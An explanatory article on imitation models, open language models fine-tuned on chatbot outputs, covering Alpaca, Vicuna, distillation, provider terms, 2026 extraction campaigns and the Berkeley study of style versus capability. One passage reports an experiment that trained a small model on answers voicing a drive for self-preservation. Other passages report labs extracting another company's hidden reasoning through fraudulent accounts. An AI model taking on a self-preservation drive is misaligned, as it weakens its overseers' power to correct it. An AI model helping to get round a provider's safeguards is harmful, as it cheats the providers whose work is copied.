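# Open models trained on proprietary chatbot outputs and the traits they inherited

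## What an imitation model is

An imitation model is an open language model, one whose weights anyone can download, that a developer has trained further on text from a proprietary chatbot such as ChatGPT. The chatbot's owner keeps its weights and training data hidden, so the developer can work only from the chatbot's answers. Two well-known early examples are Alpaca and Vicuna, both from 2023. Alpaca's developers used answers from OpenAI's Davinci-003 model, and Vicuna's used conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. The model that produces the training text is called the teacher, and the model trained on it is called the student.

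Developers hoped to get a commercial product's abilities cheaply by fine-tuning an open model on the product's replies. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) explains that anyone can collect these replies once a company lets customers query its model, so in theory open models would always keep up. The researchers, all at UC Berkeley, found that their own copies of ChatGPT matched its style far better than its accuracy. This gap depends on what such fine-tuning does to a model and on what the model was like beforehand.

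### The base model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers feed the model a very large amount of text and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next at each position. LLaMA, the Meta model family that many imitators built on in 2023, ranged from 6.7 to 65.2 billion weights. It was pretrained on 1.0 to 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023). To predict that much text well, a model has to learn grammar, many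 facts and some programming.

At this stage it is a base model and awkward to use. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The reply is useless as an answer, but it is a fair prediction of what comes next, since one exercise often follows another on a page of exercises.

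A second example shows that a base model can fail to answer a question even when it has the knowledge to do so. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. It did answer the question on about half of its attempts, so its weights contained what it needed, but it lacked the habit of answering.

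### Instruction tuning and its loss

Instruction tuning teaches the base model that habit. Developers collect requests, pair each with a good answer, and continue training the model on the pairs. They usually call this supervised fine-tuning. Jurafsky and Martin stress that the objective is still to predict the next token, as in pretraining, and that only the text is different.

There is also far less imitation data than pretraining data. Wang and colleagues counted 52,002 examples in Alpaca's dataset, with an average answer of about 65 tokens. That is about 3.4 million answer tokens, or roughly one for every 300,000 tokens used to pretrain the smallest LLaMA.

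A single number, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the answers, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, it is

$$L = -\sum_{t_j \in Y} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here *Y* is the set of answer tokens, *t<sub>j</sub>* is one token, *t<sub>&lt;j</sub>* is everything before it, and *p<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the model computes with its current weights *θ*. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an unlikely token adds a lot. The request is part of *t<sub>&lt;j</sub>*, but its tokens add nothing to the loss. In a conversation of several turns, the loss counts all of the assistant's turns and none of the user's, so the student is trained to write like the chatbot and not like its users.

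Suppose the request is to name the capital of Australia, and the teacher answers, "Sure! The capital is Canberra." The probabilities below are invented, but a base model might give similar ones before any tuning. The logarithms are natural.

| Answer token | Probability | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| ! | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| capital | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 |
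| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| marker that ends the answer | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| **Total** | | **10.74** |

The cheerful opening and the decision to stop after one sentence account for 7.60 of the total loss of 10.74, or about 71%, while the fact, "Canberra", accounts for 5%. If training raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.01 to 0.50, the loss falls by 3.91, whereas complete certainty about "Canberra" would reduce it by only 0.51. If the model did not know the answer and gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.01, that word would add 4.61 to the loss, the same as "Sure" before training, because the formula does not weight words by importance.

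Some researchers have tried training methods that treat some tokens differently from others. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) separates "capability tokens", such as code and numbers, from "style tokens" that carry tone or discourse, such as "wait" and "but". Its method takes the capability tokens from the teacher and lets the student generate its own style tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) changes how the loss weights requests and answers. The conventional loss gives request tokens a weight of 0 and answer tokens a weight of 1. The paper proposes other values, partly because full weight on the answers may lead a model to overfit to common response patterns. Imitation models trained with the conventional loss face this risk because chatbot answers contain many such patterns.

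### Where a chatbot's manner comes from

Those patterns were expensive to make. For InstructGPT, the model from which ChatGPT took its method, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The work had three steps:

1. The contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
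2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. From the rankings the researchers trained a reward model, which computes a score for how much a person would like an answer.
3. The fine-tuned model answered a further 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights towards answers with higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model of step 1.

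The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The added training took far less computing than pretraining. For the largest model, step 1 took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

ChatGPT was trained the same way, with dialogues added. OpenAI (2022) had its trainers play both the user and the assistant, then rank alternative replies. OpenAI said ChatGPT was wordy partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

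An imitator can skip nearly all of this. The contractors' preferences have already shaped every answer the chatbot gives, so a model trained on those answers picks up the result without rankings, a reward model or reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, estimates that one piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt. Gudibande and colleagues paid nothing for their broad dataset, because ChatGPT's users had already posted the conversations on the web. They concluded that one group can easily mimic the persona and behaviour of another's product, without costly annotation of its own, if their base models are equally good. That condition matters because LLaMA was weaker than the model underlying ChatGPT.

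### Distillation and imitation

Training one model on another's output is older than chatbots. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on the method in language models, traces it to Bucilua and colleagues in 2006, who generated synthetic data from a large model and trained a small one on it. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method the name "distillation". In that paper, the student model was trained to match the probabilities the teacher model computed for every possible answer, not just the teacher's top answer.

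The probabilities a model gives to the answers it rejects hold a lot of information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than the chance it gives to a carrot, and the ratio reflects how the classifier generalises. When Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the smaller network. After a correction to one setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could have learnt what a 3 looks like only from the probability of "3" that the large network gave to pictures of other digits.

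For a language model, the same method compares two whole distributions at each position. If *q* is the teacher's probability and *k* runs over every token in the vocabulary, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{j}\sum_{k} q(k \mid t_{<j}) \log p_\theta(k \mid t_{<j})$$

In the Canberra example, the teacher might assign a probability of 0.95 to "Canberra", 0.04 to "Sydney" and almost none to "Paris". A student with access only to the text gets "Canberra", while one with access to the probabilities also gets the information that Sydney is the most likely wrong answer.

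The literature calls the first arrangement white-box distillation and the second black-box distillation. Only the second is practical with a closed teacher such as GPT-5, and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses as the standard method. Lambert derives the link between the two. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities over all possible answers, but there are too many answers to sum over. Instead, the teacher writes one answer, which is treated as the only answer it would ever give. The sum then reduces to the student's negative log probability for each token in that answer, which is the fine-tuning loss.

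Imitation from text thus has the same target as white-box distillation but much less information about it. Its practical advantage is that any chatbot can serve as teacher to any student. White-box distillation matches probabilities token by token, so teacher and student must divide text into the same tokens, which in practice mostly limits the method to models from one company's family.

In everyday use, "distillation" now covers both. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines it as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. The company used the word this way when it accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. "Imitation model" is a narrower term for a model whose teacher is someone else's product, where the imitator has no access to the teacher's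 weights, training data or token probabilities.

The term also fits the models of 2023 better than recent ones. Alpaca and Vicuna were LLaMA models fine-tuned on a chatbot's text, with no other training after LLaMA. In a later note, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes such text as the start of a long process for the leading open models of 2026, whose developers then generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning. He thinks the text's share of the models' final performance is shrinking. Such a model may carry traces of a teacher without being an imitation model in the 2023 sense.

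### What there is to copy

Gudibande and colleagues distinguish local imitation, which copies a chatbot on a single task such as judging the sentiment of tweets, from broad imitation, which tries to copy everything it does. Broad imitation is harder because the developer needs an extremely varied set of examples, and the student has to generalise from them as the teacher would to requests outside that set. Alpaca and Vicuna were attempts at broad imitation.

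A chatbot also has two kinds of traits that a student might acquire. A capability is something a model can do correctly, such as writing a function that passes its tests. A disposition is how it tends to behave when it could behave otherwise. Ouyang and colleagues report a clear example of a disposition. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replies that there is no way to predict this accurately, lists the factors involved and only then mentions that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The reply includes the right answer, so the model was capable of giving it. The researchers suspect that the model hedged because they had told their contractors to reward "epistemic humility".

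Much of the research literature calls a disposition a "propensity". *PropensityBench* (2025) contrasts what a model can do with dangerous tools with what it would do, and finds that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. The two are harder to separate in a test score, where a refusal and a wrong answer can both score zero. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compares systems with similar capabilities and finds that differences in propensities, such as risk aversion or a readiness to make claims beyond one's knowledge, predictably change how well the systems perform.

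Two models with similar factual knowledge can still differ widely in manner. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets. It scored 49.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, after training on ShareGPT conversations, and 49.7 after training on SuperNI, a collection of older language-processing tasks with short answers. They then had GPT-4 compare each model's open-ended answers with Davinci-003's. The ShareGPT model won 70.5% of its comparisons and the SuperNI model won 4.2%. GPT-4's judgments strongly favor long and varied text, which inflates the gap, but length and variety are themselves part of a model's manner.

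A student model trained on a chatbot's text can take on a disposition from that text while losing some of its own capability. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, was trained on answers that expressed concern for animal welfare or a drive for self-preservation. The answers were rewritten by GPT-4.1 in one version and by Qwen itself in the other. GPT-4.1's text produced the stronger trait for both traits tested, and it also did more damage to the student's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Using a stronger teacher did not remove the damage, which the paper attributes to the difference between the teacher's text and what the student would have written. This evidence covers only two traits in one small model.

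## How chatbot outputs became training data for open models

Chatbot text has reached open models in four ways. Some developers had a model generate thousands of requests and paid a provider for the answers. Others collected conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. From mid-2023, larger projects extended and merged these collections. Chatbot text also spread across the web, and developers gathered it with their pretraining data whether they wanted it or not.

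### Generated instructions

Instruction tuning needs tens of thousands of varied requests, and people are slow to write them. *Self-Instruct* (2022) points out that inventing a new task takes creativity and solving it takes expertise. Its authors handed both jobs to GPT-3, the plain base model. They started with a pool of 175 tasks written by people and repeated four steps:

1. A program picks eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and sets them out as a list.
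2. GPT-3 continues the list with new instructions.
3. For each new instruction, GPT-3 writes an answer, and an example input if the task needs one.
4. A filter drops instructions that share too long a run of words with one already in the pool, and those about images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not handle. The rest join the pool.

The second step turns a base model's habit of following one exercise with another into an advantage.

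The loop produced about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked examples. The researchers checked 200 by hand and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this text, which it had written itself, so it could not pick up another model's manner.

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford used the loop to train one model to imitate another. For *Alpaca* (2023), they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples and put the cost of reproducing the model at under $600, most of which went to OpenAI for the text. Their most important change to the loop was to replace GPT-3 with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the teacher. They also had the new teacher write 20 instructions at a time and kept one example per instruction instead of two or three, which made the data much cheaper.

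Alpaca was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, although it is often described as a copy of ChatGPT. Text-davinci-003 was a different product, part of the InstructGPT line that OpenAI sold to programmers. Alpaca's developers used it to answer single requests, and its answers were short. Peng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, later gave Alpaca's instructions to GPT-4. By Wang and colleagues' count, the average answer grew from 65 tokens to 162, and because the instructions were the same, the extra length came from GPT-4.

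Many of Alpaca's answers were also wrong. Volunteers who maintain a corrected copy, Alpaca-Cleaned, report that the original contained empty answers and instructions that referred to web pages the model could not open. They estimate that about 80% of the answers to mathematics problems were incorrect. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to grade every example out of five, and only 9,229 of the 52,002 scored 4.5 or more. Fine-tuning trains a student model to imitate the wrong answers as strongly as the right ones, and the student learns the same tone and layout from both.

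### Shared conversations

In December 2022 two developers released ShareGPT, a browser extension that let ChatGPT users publish a conversation at a public web address. LMSYS, a research group centred on UC Berkeley, collected about 70,000 of these conversations to train Vicuna. LMSYS's *Vicuna*, the post announcing the model, describes adapting Alpaca's training scripts to multi-turn conversations and claims 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on a preliminary evaluation. A later version, Vicuna v1.5, used around 125,000 conversations, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*.

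To prepare the training data, LMSYS converted the saved web pages back into Markdown, the plain-text notation ChatGPT uses for headings, bold type and bullet points. Vicuna therefore learnt to predict ChatGPT's formatting marks along with its words.

The ShareGPT data differed from Alpaca's in both requests and answers. Real people had written the requests, often following up on earlier replies, and the answers were much longer. Wang and colleagues measured the datasets that they used for their own fine-tuning:

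| Dataset | Author of the requests | Author of the answers | Examples | Average turns | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 82,439 | 1.0 | 29 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 1.0 | 65 |
| Alpaca with GPT-4's answers | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 1.0 | 162 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT's users | Mostly ChatGPT | 168,864 | 3.2 | 358 |

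Answers in the ShareGPT data are more than five times as long as those in Alpaca's, which leaves far more room for introductions, caveats and closing summaries.

The best public evidence on topics comes from a different collection. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations, and gathered a million. Help with writing made up roughly three fifths of a classified sample of English requests, while coding, factual questions and mathematics made up about 6% or 7% each. People who choose to publish a conversation on ShareGPT may have other interests, but if the mix was even roughly similar, most of the data trained student models to write prose and little of it taught them facts.

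LMSYS did not release its conversations. An anonymous user soon uploaded a similar collection to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. According to its card, the uploader cut about 100,000 conversations to 53,000 by removing those that were not in English, had garbled text, or contained phrases taken as signs of "AI moralizing", such as "text-based AI language model" and "please refrain". The card doesn't count removals by reason, so the drop of nearly half is weak evidence of how common refusals were. The list of phrases does show that ChatGPT's stock language was conspicuous enough for people to filter it by keyword within months.

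Two other projects from spring 2023 mixed their sources. For Koala, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley started with about 60,000 ShareGPT conversations and kept about 30,000 after removing duplicates and text in other languages. They added ChatGPT's answers from a question-answering dataset, and one version also used several open datasets, including some written by people. Human raters liked the version trained only on ChatGPT's text at least as well as the one that included the open datasets. The company Nomic AI built GPT4All by sending about a million prompts in one week to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. This cost about $500 in OpenAI fees, and 437,605 examples remained after cleaning. For one release of its next model, GPT4All-J, Nomic AI removed every example that contained the phrase "AI language model".

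### Larger successors

ShareGPT could supply only the conversations users posted. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed that limit by using ChatGPT for both sides of the conversation. One copy wrote the user's turns and another replied, producing a dataset of about 1.5 million dialogues called UltraChat. The researchers steered the topics by starting from questions about the world, requests for new writing, and passages of existing text to summarise, rewrite or discuss. When given only the conversation so far, the simulated user tended to slip into the assistant's role, so the researchers added prompts to keep it in the user's role.

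ChatGPT wrote every word of the dialogues, so its habits went into the dataset unchecked. Hugging Face selected about 200,000 of the dialogues to train a model called Zephyr. According to the card for this subset, the team corrected capitalisation errors in around 5% of the data and removed dialogues in which the assistant said it had no emotions or opinions, because ChatGPT had said so even in reply to factual questions that called for neither.

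Developers then began to merge these datasets. One of them, known as Teknium, compiled OpenHermes from 242,000 examples, mostly written by GPT-4, in datasets that other people had already published. A later version has about a million. Teknium also filtered out refusals, disclaimers and phrases like "As an AI", deliberately weakening some of the most recognisable traits of the chatbots that wrote the examples. A model trained on OpenHermes therefore learns indirectly from several chatbots, but from a filtered selection of their outputs. If it rarely refuses requests, that alone does not show whether refusals are hard to inherit or were missing from its training data.

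### Chatbot text on the open web

Developers can also collect chatbot text unintentionally. Pretraining corpora come largely from web crawls, and the web has contained a growing amount of ChatGPT's writing since late 2022. While building FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens drawn from 96 web snapshots, Hugging Face looked for this writing by counting expressions that ChatGPT overuses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their combined frequency was roughly level until early 2023 and then rose steeply. The measure is crude, since people also use these expressions and may have picked some of them up from ChatGPT, but the timing is hard to explain without ChatGPT.

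Some of this text reaches finished products. In December 2023 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a request, saying it would violate OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that xAI had accidentally collected some. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave a similar account in the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. It said that it had not deliberately used synthetic data to pretrain the base model, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers by OpenAI's models, and that the base model might have learnt from them indirectly.

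Both explanations suited the companies that gave them, and outsiders cannot check either without the training data. Still, both are plausible, and they make it harder to tell from a model's traits which chatbot's outputs it was fine-tuned on. The pretraining data for a base model in 2021 contained almost no chatbot answers, but recent pretraining data contains many, so a phrase typical of ChatGPT is now weaker evidence of deliberate imitation than it was for Alpaca or Vicuna.

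### The providers' terms

OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict using its products to train competing systems without permission, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story. One of OpenAI's exceptions allows business customers to train models that classify or sort data, provided they do not distribute the models commercially.

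The same terms give customers whatever rights OpenAI has in the text, so a customer can own an answer and still be barred from using it to train a competing model. This restriction is contractual, so it binds the people who agreed to it, and someone who downloads a file of old ChatGPT conversations may never have done so. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that providers would struggle to enforce such restrictions even against their own customers, because copyright probably does not cover text without a human author, and a court may refuse to let a company use a contract to create a right that copyright law withholds. Providers can still close a customer's account without going to court.

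Academic groups mostly passed the restriction on. Stanford limited Alpaca to non-commercial research and cited OpenAI's terms as one reason, along with LLaMA's own licence. The Vicuna and Koala demos carried similar notices. UltraChat instead had an MIT licence, which permits commercial use, although every dialogue in it came from ChatGPT. Conditions also got lost as people copied and combined datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites left out the licence for over 70% of them.

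Other developers avoided proprietary teachers. Databricks, a software company, had trained its first Dolly model on Alpaca's data and so could not offer it for commercial use. For Dolly 2.0, more than 5,000 of its employees wrote about 15,000 pairs of requests and answers. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, took existing web text and had a model write an instruction that each passage could answer. Their model outperformed all other LLaMA-based models on the Alpaca leaderboard that used no distillation data. That qualification shows how common such data had become by August 2023. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) returned to Self-Instruct's original idea of having the base model generate its own instructions.

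### Distillation in 2026

By 2026 the dispute had moved from academic groups to companies. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, as TechInformed reported. Eleven days later Anthropic published its accusation against three Chinese laboratories, with a count and a list of targets for each:

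| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests were for, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

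MiniMax alone accounts for nearly four fifths of the total, or about 250 exchanges for every example in Alpaca. DeepSeek's share is smaller than the ShareGPT data that Wang and colleagues used in 2023. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of imitation, because the requests had several purposes. Some asked Claude to grade answers, and those grades can guide a student model's reinforcement learning without the student training on Claude's prose. Others asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces text that a student can train on directly.

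Most of these requests were for skills, which a student model may or may not acquire this way, but the politically sensitive questions were an exception. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted the replies to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. If so, Claude's text would have taught those models a disposition that DeepSeek had chosen and that Claude showed only on request.

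Anthropic based its attributions on account records and technical traces that outsiders cannot inspect, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. In the same post, it called distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely apply to their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, placed the accusation in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard practice, and noted that Anthropic had itself agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In April, Semafor, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were sharing information to detect such campaigns.

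In July the White House accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation after the release of its model Kimi K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September, OpenAI had published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described an operation, active since early July, to extract the private reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before an answer. The report linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

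Four weeks later, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had "relied heavily" on outputs from GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge. OpenAI had released Astra in early September. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), which carried Reuters' summary, identified the models as Kimi K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash 1017, both from October. If the report is right, a competitor released a model trained on Astra's outputs within about six weeks of Astra's release. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) adds that the two companies turned to Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented by the next day, according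 to the Thai news site RYT9.

The Chinese government has answered more directly than the companies. In July its commerce ministry said many American firms had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, found prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models that month. Building on an open model is a different kind of borrowing, because its developers publish the weights for others to use. At a meeting in Chengdu, also in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that they said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment.

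The firmest evidence comes from Chinese developers' own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a story that AsiaOne carried on 17 November. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, researchers at Alibaba reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for dividing programming work among several agents. None of the three institutions responded to Reuters.

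The dataset built from o1's answers is only about a fifth the size of Alpaca's. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was that a team pays for an expensive, difficult answer once and, if it is useful, can keep it and train on it repeatedly. A US official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

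## The experiment that measured the gap between style and capability

LMSYS announced Vicuna on 30 March 2023, claiming that it had reached more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and of Bard, Google's chatbot. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. A footnote in the post called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but the figure soon appeared elsewhere without that warning. MBZUAI, an Abu Dhabi university that had worked on the project, gave 90% as the result in *Collaboration releases Vicuna* and argued that Vicuna undermined the belief that better chatbots need more parameters. According to Gudibande and colleagues, who published their study that May, many people in the industry had come to think that closed models would soon have no advantage over open ones.

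### Where the 90% came from

LMSYS had GPT-4 write 80 test questions and also mark the answers. The questions covered eight categories, including role-play, estimation, and coding and mathematics. For each question, LMSYS put Vicuna's answer and another model's into a single prompt and asked GPT-4 to score both out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Against ChatGPT, Vicuna scored a total of 638 to ChatGPT's 693, or 92% of ChatGPT's score.

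That percentage makes the two models sound closer than they were. The original LLaMA-13B reached 74% of Vicuna's total by the same calculation, although it often failed to follow instructions at all, so even a very weak chatbot scores well above zero. Vicuna's own total also depended on its opponent, and was 638 beside ChatGPT but 704 beside Alpaca. GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer higher on 55% of the questions and Vicuna's equal or better on the rest. LMSYS had also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics.

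In June much of the same team tried a harder test, with 80 handwritten questions that each had a follow-up (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). GPT-4 gave Vicuna-13B an average of 6.39 out of ten and GPT-3.5 an average of 7.94, which lowered the ratio of their scores to 80%. Vicuna's weakness was concentrated in certain subjects. In pairwise comparisons among six models, Vicuna won 47.5% of its humanities comparisons, against 53.8% for GPT-3.5, but only 18.0% in mathematics, against 63.8%.

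### How the Berkeley experiment worked

Gudibande and colleagues trained their own imitators of ChatGPT, varying the base model and the amount of imitation data separately. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. This let them compare the effect of more data with the effect of a better base model, using model size as a rough stand-in for quality.

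The broad dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3 (a collection that compares them with human answers), and 10,000 examples from public Discord channels where people talked to ChatGPT bots. The requests were varied, and the closest match to a typical request scored only 8% on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, compared with 61% in a similarly sized sample of SuperNI.

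The narrow dataset, NQ-synthetic, targeted a single benchmark, Natural Questions. This benchmark tests factual knowledge with short questions answerable from Wikipedia, such as what the bird in *The Lion King* is called (Zazu). The researchers took ten question-and-answer pairs from the benchmark's validation set, showed ChatGPT five of them at a time, and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000 more.

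They then tested the models in two ways. In the first, about 70 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared answers to 255 requests. For each request, a worker saw two unlabelled answers, one by ChatGPT and one by an imitation model, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Three workers judged each pair and the majority decided, according to the conference version of the study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 also judged the answers, following LMSYS's procedure for Vicuna.

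The researchers sensibly left out coding requests because crowd workers could not check the answers reliably, but this removed a subject in which imitators were far behind. When Wang and colleagues tested models on a set of programming problems, allowing ten attempts at each, a LLaMA-13B trained on ShareGPT scored 34.1% and ChatGPT scored 88.4%.

The second kind of test used benchmarks with known answers. Besides Natural Questions, the researchers used MMLU for general knowledge and HumanEval, which tests short programs written by the model by running them. The conference version added GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

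### What the raters and the benchmarks found

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The quality of these answers surprised the researchers at first. Ratings soon stopped improving with more imitation data but kept rising with a larger base model. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more than the crowd workers' did.

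On the original benchmarks, broad imitation gave no gain at any amount of data, and on some it lowered the score. The results on Natural Questions are the clearest, because the researchers also trained models for that task alone. The conference version adds a summarisation test on CNN news articles, with its own targeted dataset of ChatGPT summaries:

| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions, % correct | CNN summaries, word overlap with a reference |
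|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | Broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | Targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | Broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | Targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

Training the 13-billion-parameter model on tens of thousands of varied conversations lowered its score from 20 to 15, while training it on 6,000 short questions and answers raised its score from 20 to 27, not far from ChatGPT's 31. The researchers concluded that copying a single behaviour is much more feasible than copying everything ChatGPT can do.

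Part of the fall to 15 and part of the rise to 27 may reflect the form of the answers rather than the facts in them. Natural Questions is scored by exact match, so a model that has learnt to chat may lose a point for putting the right name inside a sentence. The researchers' prompt asked for one or two words at most, which should have reduced this problem. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

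The CNN column is an exception to the general finding, since broad imitation helped there at both sizes. The exception is modest because the score counts the words that a model's summary shares with a reference summary, and a model can raise it partly by learning the usual length and style of a summary.

### The measurements of style

To explain why the workers liked models that did so poorly on benchmarks, the researchers measured how closely the imitators' answers resembled ChatGPT's. They compared each answer with one that ChatGPT had given to the same request. ChatGPT varies from one attempt to the next, so they also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first and treated the result as a rough upper bound. The middle columns are for models trained on 20, 80 and 150 million tokens:

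| Measure | LLaMA | 20M | 80M | 150M | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a list when ChatGPT's answer does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's answer does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
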